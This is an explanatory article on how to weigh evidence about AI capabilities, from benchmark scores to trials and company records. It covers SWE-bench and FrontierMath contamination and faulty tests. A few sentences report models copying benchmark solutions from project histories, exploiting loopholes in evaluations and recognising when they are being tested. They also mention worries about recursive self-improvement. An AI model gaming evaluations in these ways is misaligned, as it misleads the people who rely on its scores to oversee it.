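# Evidence about AI capabilities, from benchmarks to real-world results: what is easy to test and what is informative

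## The kinds of evidence and where the idea of a spectrum comes from

Evidence about AI capabilities consists of the test scores, experiments, business records and statistics that people use to judge what AI systems can do. AI companies publish some of it whenever they release a new system, and academics and non-profit groups produce more, but companies keep a good deal private. Different kinds of evidence often support different conclusions. One way to weigh them is to arrange them along a spectrum. Benchmark scores are at one end because they are quick and cheap to obtain but not very informative about real work. Measurements of real output are at the other end because they are more informative but slow, costly or secret.

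Several kinds of evidence could help answer whether AI can do much of the work of a software engineer, or of a research engineer, who writes and runs the code for experiments at an AI company. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, would measure the share of, say, 500 programming problems that an AI system solved. An experienced engineer who graded the system's code would report whether she would accept it as written into a real product. A field trial, which randomly chooses the engineers or tasks that get AI, would measure how much AI changed the time real jobs took. A company's records would show how much code its staff shipped before and after they started using AI, and perhaps whether its products came out sooner. National statistics would show, after a delay, whether software firms across the economy were hiring fewer engineers or getting more work out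 of each one.

These answers can all be correct and still be very different. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal data showing that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported the figure but warned that the real productivity gain was unclear. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, applied standard economic assumptions to the same figure and concluded that coding agents had made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

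### Capability, performance, use and impact

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model plus a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for instance in a web browser or on a command line, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, illustrated the difference between a chatbot and an agent with a small programming job. A chatbot can draft a simple script, while a capable agent could also write the tests, find the bugs, search the web and ask people for help. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI and what they achieve without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised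 trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so that the groups should not differ systematically in anything else.

Four further terms are easy to confuse. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, performance is what it did on a given occasion, use is how much people employ it, and impact is what changes as a result. Suppose an agent can repair nine in ten of the bugs in a bank's software when it has full access to the code and several hours for each bug. Its capability is that success rate under those conditions. In a test that stops it after ten minutes, it repairs four in ten, which is its performance on that test. The bank's security department keeps the agent away from most of the code, so the engineers use it for only one bug in twenty. The repairs have no noticeable impact on customers, because each one still waits two weeks for a manager's approval. Someone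 who saw only the customers' experience would think the agent worthless, while someone who knew only its capability might expect it to replace the bank's engineers soon.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a system will do once people deploy it. Benchmark designers favour tasks that they can specify precisely and grade automatically. Developers find these tasks the easiest to optimise for, which inflates scores. But designers also tend to run the tests on small budgets and over short periods, which lowers scores.

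In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a gap between capability and reliability. A system may succeed at a task often enough to impress people and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. He recalls that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, everyone expected working agents within a week because they thought only capability mattered. Cotra suspects that unreliability is itself a missing capability: the ability to notice and correct one's own errors. If she is right, one improvement could close the gap quickly. Narayanan thinks it will more likely close slowly, though he grants that this is not logically necessary.

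### Cotra's statement of the spectrum

The spectrum in the form used here comes from Cotra, who advised Open Philanthropy for years and now works at METR. She described it in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded on 20 October 2025 and published in February 2026. They were discussing the fear that an AI company might discover that its own systems were greatly speeding up its research, and tell nobody. Asked what the law should make such companies disclose, Cotra replied that there was a spectrum of evidence, and that benchmark results were "the easiest to test but the least informative".

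Her main complaint was that benchmarks saturate. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve until the best systems cluster near the top, then researchers write a harder benchmark and the cycle repeats. She said that even if a system scored 100% on every benchmark then in existence, she would not be confident that it could threaten the world, so she doubted that benchmarks alone would ever lead anyone to sound an alarm.

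She put observed productivity at the far end of the spectrum. If a company can see that it is making discoveries faster than it used to, that is "a very late but also very clear signal". In between, she put evidence such as staff surveys, internal trials, and the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews.

The word "late" introduces timing, which is separate from how easy evidence is to collect and how informative it is. Accurate evidence is no use if it arrives after the harm is done. Cotra said she could not find indicators that were both early enough to act on and realistic enough that a sceptic could not dismiss them. Her ranking is also for one narrow question, whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dangerously. A hospital choosing between two systems for summarising patients' notes might rank the evidence quite differently.

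Since the interview, a benchmark result has changed Cotra's expectations considerably, which counts a little against her ranking of benchmarks as the least informative kind of evidence. On 14 January 2026 she made a set of forecasts for the year. Within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged the ones on software engineering much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. She changed her mind because of a result from METR's suite of programming tasks, which is a benchmark, though an unusually hard and careful one.

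Roughly the kind of evidence at the top of the ranking arrived in November 2026, a year after Cotra described it, when METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Cotra took this as a warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy looked to have been crossed already. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.)

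But METR derived the 1.9 estimate from benchmark scores, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which an Anthropic co-founder acknowledges that the company "redacted a lot", so outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. A good part of this evidence's value came from access. Benchmark results that only insiders had seen were among the more informative evidence the company held, so ranking evidence by method alone would miss part of what makes it valuable.

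### Two calls for proposals

On 10 November 2023, two years before the interview, Cotra (2023) announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that Open Philanthropy would fund new benchmarks for AI agents. It would also fund almost any other research that might help people understand the real-world effects of language models over the next few years.

The case for new benchmarks was that existing ones could not settle the disagreement between people who expected AI to outdo human professionals within five to twenty years and people who expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most existing benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. The few that tested agents mostly had them play text games or fetch simple facts from websites, and even a perfect score on those would not show how close an agent was to doing a job. Open Philanthropy cited a 2022 forecasting tournament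 on catastrophic risks, in which participants who worried about AI and those who did not made the same forecasts for two well-known benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, so reaching the predicted scores could not show which group was right.

The foundation asked for benchmarks with high construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. In practice, this meant tasks from real professions. It wanted some of the tasks to be consequential, the kind that take an expert several hours or more, and it wanted scores to rise gradually rather than jump from near zero to near perfect.

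The broader call invited almost every other kind of evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* suggested randomised trials of productivity, properly sampled polls, long interviews with people using agents in businesses, collections of case studies from ordinary users, economic indicators and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy closed this call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, and closed the benchmark call that July after making $25 million in grants.

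Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the broader call had drawn much less interest. She said this was because it is hard to think of good ways to measure AI other than benchmarks, even though everyone agrees that benchmarks have serious weaknesses. Agent benchmarks had also arrived at a good time, when many academics wanted to move into the area.

That is probably true, but the foundation had also steered applicants toward benchmarks. It asked those whose idea suited the benchmark call to apply there instead of to the broader call. It warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under the broader call and might take longer over the ones it accepted. A notice from the time, *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, also described the benchmark call as significantly more detailed. Researchers who could choose between the calls therefore had good reason to propose a benchmark.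 The ratio of more than twelve to one also compares dollars granted, not applications, so it is a poor measure of what researchers would have liked to do.

According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes for AI safety had already used several of the benchmarks by early 2025 to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biology research. The benchmarks also quickly became less challenging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The broader call's most visible product is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters detailed questions about the coming months and years and then checks who was right.

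### The neglected middle

Narayanan had made a related complaint some months before Cotra's interview, in a conversation with her that *Asterisk* magazine published in April 2025. He said that people tend to look at two extremes, "pure benchmarks or pure vibes", and leave the huge space between them undeveloped. He gave the uplift study as an example of what belongs there. He also wanted measures of reliability and more attention to how much damage errors do. He thought a tool that writes research reports was more useful at the time than an agent that shops, partly because a badly written paragraph does less harm than a mistaken purchase.

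Narayanan's spectrum differs slightly from Cotra's: hers ends with observed output, which is among the hardest evidence to get, while his ends with personal impressions, which are even easier to get than benchmark results. Impressions can still be useful. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and makes it go first, so he always wins. When he asks why he is so good, the model may suggest that he can read robot minds. The game takes a minute and exposes a confusion about turn-taking that a good mathematics score would not reveal.

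Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades, while Cotra thinks a far more abrupt change has a good chance of starting inside the AI companies. Yet when she asked how he would respond to internal trials, logs and surveys that showed a company handing broad authority to its AI systems, he said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. This may be the best argument for the upper end of the spectrum, because people who would be unconvinced by each other's benchmarks can still agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

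Some researchers have started to gather evidence from the middle of the spectrum. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations," in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in the real world and people closely study what it did. In the first, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store with only one manual intervention, which was avoidable. A single run like this can establish that something is possible, but not how often the agent would succeed, which is what an employer would want to know.

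Trials also have problems. In a new study of software developers, METR (2026) found that some had grown so used to AI that they chose which tasks to submit so that they could avoid working without it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six traditions with different aims rather than placing them on a single scale. For example, benchmarkers want to compare systems, researchers from the social and clinical sciences run trials to see how systems affect the people who use them, and engineers in fields like autonomous driving want guarantees about the worst case. Benchmarking accounted for 57% of the papers and real-world impact for 3.2%, or four papers. Burden and colleagues chose their sample for variety and warn that it may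 overrepresent benchmarking, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very wide.

The aims can also conflict. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that a test which helps developers build a model is useless for proving that the model works, because they have trained the model for that test. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the questions private, but that makes it harder for the public to check the auditor.

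## What testability and informativeness mean

It helps to split testability into five parts: cost, speed, repeatability, agreement between scorers, and access. Evidence can be easy to get in one of these ways and hard to get in another, as with an auditor's private questions. Informativeness is how far a result should change a reasonable person's belief about a stated question. The question has to be stated because the same result can nearly settle one question and have no bearing on another.

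### The five parts of testability

Benchmarks are cheap and fast to run. Writing the questions takes work, but a program can then ask them and mark the answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), people often see benchmarks as economical enough for AI companies to run regularly while developing a model. Trials on people raise ethical questions and are complicated to organise, and Burden and colleagues note that this kind of research is mostly slower than AI development. A company can easily release a new model before anyone has published a trial of the old one.

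Repeatability is whether a second team that follows the same procedure gets the same result. Benchmarks do well here too, because every system faces the same conditions and any difference in scores should come from the systems. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes repeating a result from repeating the conclusion drawn from it. A second team might reproduce every score on a programming benchmark to within a point, then swap a few tasks and find that a different model comes first. Nguyen cites research arguing that such small changes can substantially reorder the rankings.

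Scorers agree much more easily on a multiple-choice answer than on a legal brief. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge, as *Reality Check* (2025) reports, because some qualities are hard to score at scale any other way. A single model that grades everything may be very consistent, but it can make the same mistakes throughout.

Whether outsiders can get evidence has little to do with how much it costs to produce. A company may spend almost nothing to record how fast its researchers are making discoveries, but outsiders cannot get that record at any price. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do not consider benchmark scores sensitive but are wary of revealing how quickly they find better algorithms. If a company's rate is high, competitors will try to copy it, and if the rate is low, investors may lose confidence. She suggested that a third party could collect the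 figures and publish an anonymous total for the industry, though there are so few companies that people might guess which figures belong to which company.

### The likelihood ratio, with an example

Suppose the manager of a software team wants to know whether AI would at least double the team's output. She initially thinks there is a 20% chance. She could look at a benchmark score or pay for a randomised trial. The numbers in this example are invented.

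A system that can double her team's output has a 0.95 probability of scoring high on the benchmark, and a system that cannot has a 0.70 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. Her starting belief of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 1.36 to 4, so a high score should raise her belief to about 25%.

The probability of a clearly positive trial result would be 0.80 if AI doubles output and 0.05 if it does not. Such a result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16, which would raise the odds that AI doubles output from 1 to 4 to 16 to 4, or the probability from 20% to 80%.

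| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance of a good result if AI doubles output | Chance of a good result if it does not | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.95 | 0.70 | 25% | 4% | 0.05 bits |
| Trial | 0.80 | 0.05 | 80% | 5% | 0.35 bits |

On these numbers, the benchmark is much better at ruling out a doubling of her team's output than at confirming one. A low score would lower her belief to 4%, slightly further than a disappointing trial would, because a system good enough to double output would hardly ever fail the benchmark, whereas the trial would miss one real doubling in five.

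The manager has to choose what to pay for before she knows how it will turn out, so she needs an average over the good and bad results. Expected information provides one. It is the uncertainty she has now minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. For a belief p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

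At 20% this comes to 0.722 bits, the most that even a perfect answer could give her. She has a 75% chance of seeing a high benchmark score, which would leave 0.817 bits of uncertainty, and a 25% chance of seeing a low one, which would leave 0.242. The benchmark's expected information is therefore 0.722 − (0.75 × 0.817 + 0.25 × 0.242), or about 0.05 bits. The same calculation for the trial gives 0.35 bits.

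The trial is about seven times as informative, but if the benchmark costs a hundredth as much, it gives about fourteen times as much information per dollar. A hundred benchmarks wouldn't necessarily be a better purchase than one trial, because similar benchmarks tend to share the same errors. One high score also can't raise the manager's confidence above 25%, which is too low if she wants to be fairly sure before she reorganises the team. She should probably check the benchmark first, because a quarter of the time the score will be low and she can save the cost of the trial.

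The likelihood ratio also depends on how many other systems get the same result. As a benchmark saturates, the 0.70 rises towards 0.95, and a high score is eventually no longer informative.

### Noise and bias

Evidence can be uninformative because of noise or bias. Noise comes from having too few observations. If a model gets 87% on a test of 448 questions, the score has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way because of chance in the choice of questions, so a model that gets 85% may be just as good. Asking four times as many questions would halve the margin. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on how to judge benchmarks, Reuel complains that almost none of them distinguish signal from noise.

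Bias comes from measuring the wrong thing, and more observations don't reduce it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a company that uses a language model to judge its customer-support agent's replies. The judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. The company then updates the agent, and the true share of good replies rises by two percentage points, to 65%. But the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies. This might happen because language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. As a result, the measured share of good replies falls by a quarter of a percentage point, even though the agent has improved. Testing the agent on ten times as many conversations would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

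### Construct validity and external validity

Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so a test has to break it down into things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that this breakdown is right. Open Philanthropy asked for construct validity in new benchmarks. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses "proxy displacement" for the common habit of treating a convenient score as a measure of something complicated without evidence of construct validity.

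Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it cited the model's score of 87% as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Someone else might take the same score to mean that Claude can write a research paper, or that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts even Anthropic's claim, because answering multiple-choice questions doesn't necessarily take reasoning and three sciences are narrow evidence for such a general conclusion.

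External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. A test of addition that uses neatly typed sums may measure addition well but still be a poor guide to how a system will handle photographs of crumpled receipts. A test can also predict performance in other settings without measuring what it is meant to measure. If models with high GPQA scores are reliably good at homework, a parent doesn't need to care whether GPQA measures reasoning.

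### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have dealt with much the same problem for decades. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint when they intend it to stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that surrogate endpoints are attractive because trials can be smaller, quicker and cheaper. A benchmark score that stands in for usefulness at work is attractive for the same reasons.

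In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. A valid surrogate is one for which testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that once researchers know the surrogate's value for a patient, learning which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome. Prentice wrote the condition for the time until a patient dies or falls ill, but in a simplified form it is

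P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome.

For AI, let S be a system's benchmark score, T its usefulness at work, and Z which system it is. The condition then requires any two systems with the same score to be equally useful. It fails if one company has trained its model on the benchmark's questions and another has not.

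A marker that predicts how patients will do is not necessarily a good surrogate, a lesson that *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* draws from a trial called CAST. People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress the extra beats would save lives. In CAST, researchers gave 755 such patients encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. A developer who trains a model specifically to raise a benchmark score is in roughly the same position as those doctors, because the score may have been a good sign only while nobody was trying to change it.

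CAST also shows that good trials can have limited external validity. The review of flecainide criticizes how doctors later avoided the drug in patients with quite different heart conditions, who had not been in the trial.

Prentice's condition is very strict, because the surrogate has to account for everything a treatment does to the outcome, including through side effects. The trial-reporting checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Later statisticians compared many trials to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more.

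Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this later approach to AI products. It suits them better because a typical benchmark scores a model's answers while the outcome concerns its users, so the two can't be measured on the same subject, as they could be on a patient. A company would instead check whether past updates that raised the score also helped customers more. Schultzberg proves that a test can meet Prentice's condition within every update and still be useless for predicting which updates will help, or fail it within every update and predict perfectly.

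He tried the method on 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. He had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Although both the ratings and the clicks were fairly precise, the differences in ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in how the headlines affected clicks, after he corrected for noise. His rule would have let a headline skip testing on readers only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so none qualified. The result doesn't discredit AI judges in general, since clarity was an odd thing to rate if the aim was to predict clicks.

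Schultzberg also shows that past records can understate or overstate how well a score predicts outcomes. In one example, a score explains 60% of the variation in the true effects, but noisy measurements make it look like 24%. In another, he constructs two groups of updates. The score is unrelated to the outcome within each group, but seems to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined. Similarly, a chart that plots several years of AI models together could look convincing only because newer models tend to be better at most things.

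Even a good surrogate needs checking after people start to rely on it. Once a company releases updates based only on their scores, it no longer learns how those updates would have performed in a trial, so it won't notice if the scores stop predicting trial results. Schultzberg proposes that the company keep running trials on a random sample of the updates it would otherwise release untested.

### Timeliness

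Evidence is timely if it arrives before the decision it could affect. Cotra said that observed productivity is a late signal. A company might need only an afternoon to learn from its records that its discoveries doubled last quarter, but that evidence would come too late to warn it before research sped up.

It is hard to find early signs that are also, in Cotra's words, "clearly valid and not easy to dismiss". Rumours, for example, are early but easy to dismiss. Cotra said that people in the San Francisco Bay Area who know staff at AI companies sometimes get a sense of what is coming, but nobody can use gossip from parties to persuade governments in Washington, London or Brussels to do something costly.

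She worries about a situation in which society might have six, 12 or 18 months between learning that AI had taken over AI research and the arrival of radically superhuman systems. She would want companies to spend that time using their AI systems to protect people against later systems instead of to speed up research. A delay of a few months could therefore matter a lot, and a trial that took a year to plan, run and publish could use up most or all of the time available.

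Everyday decisions have deadlines too. If the software manager must decide within three months whether to renew her AI subscription, and the trial would take fifteen months, she can't use the trial's 0.35 bits for that decision and has only the benchmark's 0.05 bits. The trial might help with the next renewal if the software hasn't changed too much by then.

### Whether cheap tests have to be less informative

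The idea that evidence gets less informative as it gets easier to obtain rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A test is cheap because its tasks are fixed, a program scores the answers and no other people take part.
2. Setting up a test in this way removes features of real work.
3. Those features affect whether the work succeeds.

If all three are true, cheap tests should be less informative about real work.

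The first premise describes most benchmarks well. *Reality Check* notes that most tests of generative AI consist of independent questions with no follow-up, usually with answers in a rigid form such as multiple choice or a short paragraph. But evidence can be easy to collect for other reasons. Companies keep records of their work whether or not anyone wants to study them, and these records cover real tasks done with real colleagues.

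An unsolved mathematics problem is a counterexample to the second premise. The task is fixed, and if the system writes its proof in a formal language, a program can check it. Yet solving the problem is real work that mathematicians wanted done before anyone thought of using it as a test. The test is easy to run because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Such a result is informative about whether AI can produce new mathematics, but less so about anything else. Nguyen points out that systems able to solve research-level problems have also claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The test is also hard to repeat, because the problem is no longer unsolved once a system's proof is public.

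Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, make a similar exception for programming. They argue that evaluators can test code in a closed environment that resembles the one where people will use it, but that this is impossible in healthcare because so much depends on how patients behave. This seems too generous to programming benchmarks, since a program can pass every test and still be something that colleagues can't maintain or that customers didn't want. Programming is probably harder to test than mathematical proofs but easier to test than healthcare.

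Raman and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for the third premise. They reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to identify the conditions in medical scenarios. When the models received complete descriptions written by doctors, they identified the condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, and to 64% when the models held a conversation instead of answering a single question. When real users talked to the models and then decided for themselves, they were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

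So about half of the 61-point drop came from the questions and the conversation, which a better benchmark could include. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 points to what users did with the models' advice, which they think no benchmark could capture. Those 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, so they could include other differences between the tests and the trial. The 12 and 19 points for the first two steps also depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes, and all these figures come from one trial. Still, the features the original benchmark left out clearly mattered a great deal.

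Even when all three premises are true, an easy test can be good enough for comparing systems. If realistic conditions lower every system's success rate by about the same amount, the benchmark overstates their performance but still ranks them correctly. Similarly, in Schultzberg's customer-support example, if the judge is equally accurate for both versions of the agent, a real improvement of two points shows up as 1.7, which is too small but in the right direction. But nobody can tell from the benchmark alone whether the drop is the same for every system.

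Spending more does not guarantee better evidence. Suppose the software manager runs her trial on so few engineers that it has only a 15% chance of a clearly positive result if AI doubles output, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. With these invented numbers, the trial's expected information is about 0.015 bits, less than a third of the benchmark's, and it might cost a hundred times as much.

Real trials can do worse than that. The A-CURE proceedings mention the heart failure drug vesnarinone, which had opposite effects on deaths in a late-stage trial and the trial before it. The three premises therefore support a tendency among well-run studies, with many exceptions, but not a rule that ranks every benchmark below every trial.

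### How the question changes the order

One solved problem can be much better evidence than a large trial when the question is whether any AI system can do something at all. If a system produces a correct proof of a statement that nobody had managed to prove, the likelihood ratio is enormous, because that result would be almost impossible if no system could produce such proofs. The main remaining doubt is whether a person supplied the key idea. A trial of AI assistance for fifty mathematicians would take much longer, and it could easily find no average effect even if the best system solved a famous problem that same month.

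The trial is much more informative than the proof about how much AI will change a mathematics department's output. A department spends its time teaching, supervising students, choosing problems and refereeing papers. A spectacular proof is little evidence of how much AI would speed up that work, or of whether most members of the department would find the system useful.

How informative an average score is also depends on the stakes. Burden and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a program to identify pets in photographs can probably rely on its average score on a representative set of pictures. The makers of a self-driving car could miss a rare but fatal mistake if they looked only at the average.

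When the question is about the worst a system might do, a bad result is much more informative than a good one. One confirmed case of a chatbot giving lethal medical advice proves that it can happen. If evaluators try a thousand typical conversations and find no such case, they can be 95% confident only that it happens in fewer than about 0.3% of conversations. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still give lethal advice in up to about three thousand of them.

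## Automatically scored benchmarks

SWE-bench, a set of programming problems released in 2023, shows how researchers build an automatically scored benchmark and much of what can go wrong with one. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and programmers had already fixed all of them. For each problem, an AI system gets the original description and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the system. Tests in the first set failed before the human programmer's fix and should now pass. Tests in the second set passed both before and after that fix, and are run again to check that the system's change hasn't broken anything else. The system gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

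In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). New models can be scored on these 500 problems without involving more engineers.

Evaluators can have results from automatically scored benchmarks by the day a model comes out. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation on how well the model did on the foundation's puzzle games. One run of those games cost about $26,000, which is a lot for a benchmark.

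### The range in which a score is informative

Every system scores near zero on a benchmark if the questions are too hard and near 100% if they are too easy, so scores show which system is better only between those extremes.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this idea for a single question. Its power to separate the best systems is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best systems. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls away on either side. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models already know the question. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing and the benchmark depends on its hardest ones. Its designers can spread the difficulties out to make it last longer, but then they have fewer questions at each level, so the scores are noisier.

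AI systems now go from low to near-perfect scores on a benchmark very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps unpublished. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

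Corrections to the benchmark account for some of that climb. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) reports a much larger revision in June, when Epoch corrected 135 problems across all tiers of FrontierMath and removed 12. Scores then rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, which suggests that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on the new Tier 4, so the biggest jump, from 38% to 88%, reflects both better models and more accurate marking. The earlier rise, from about 5% to 38%, was already striking and came before the June revision.

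### Training on the test

SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include the benchmark's problems or solutions, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may remember a fix instead of working it out.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't explicitly specified in the problem description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project the problem comes from, added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

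OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, with 15 turns to draw out what each one had memorized. Another OpenAI model reproduced one fix exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, recited details of the description and the fix.

OpenAI chose these examples because they were striking. They prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't say by how much. Its conclusion that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark may well be right, but the evidence it published is not enough to establish this.

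One way to check for contamination is to keep some of the questions away from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 questions then in Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the questions it had, they should do better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 questions OpenAI had and 55% of the ones it didn't. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the questions OpenAI had and 42% of the ones it didn't. Epoch AI didn't consider either difference statistically significant, and with so few Tier 4 problems, only a large effect would have shown up. Still, this is better evidence about contamination than most benchmarks provide.

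Even a model that has never seen the answers may find them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the change histories of the software projects used in the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to recognise when they are being evaluated.

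### Faulty scoring

Flawed problems in a benchmark can also lower a model's score. For its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault was a test that was too strict. One problem is to write a tool that reads type hints, programmers' notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name would fail. Other tests check for work that isn't in the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one.

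If 59.4% of 138 problems are faulty, those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so systems may have had only about three points left to gain, rather than nearly 20.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. After the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with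 five engineers on each, and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full benchmark, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

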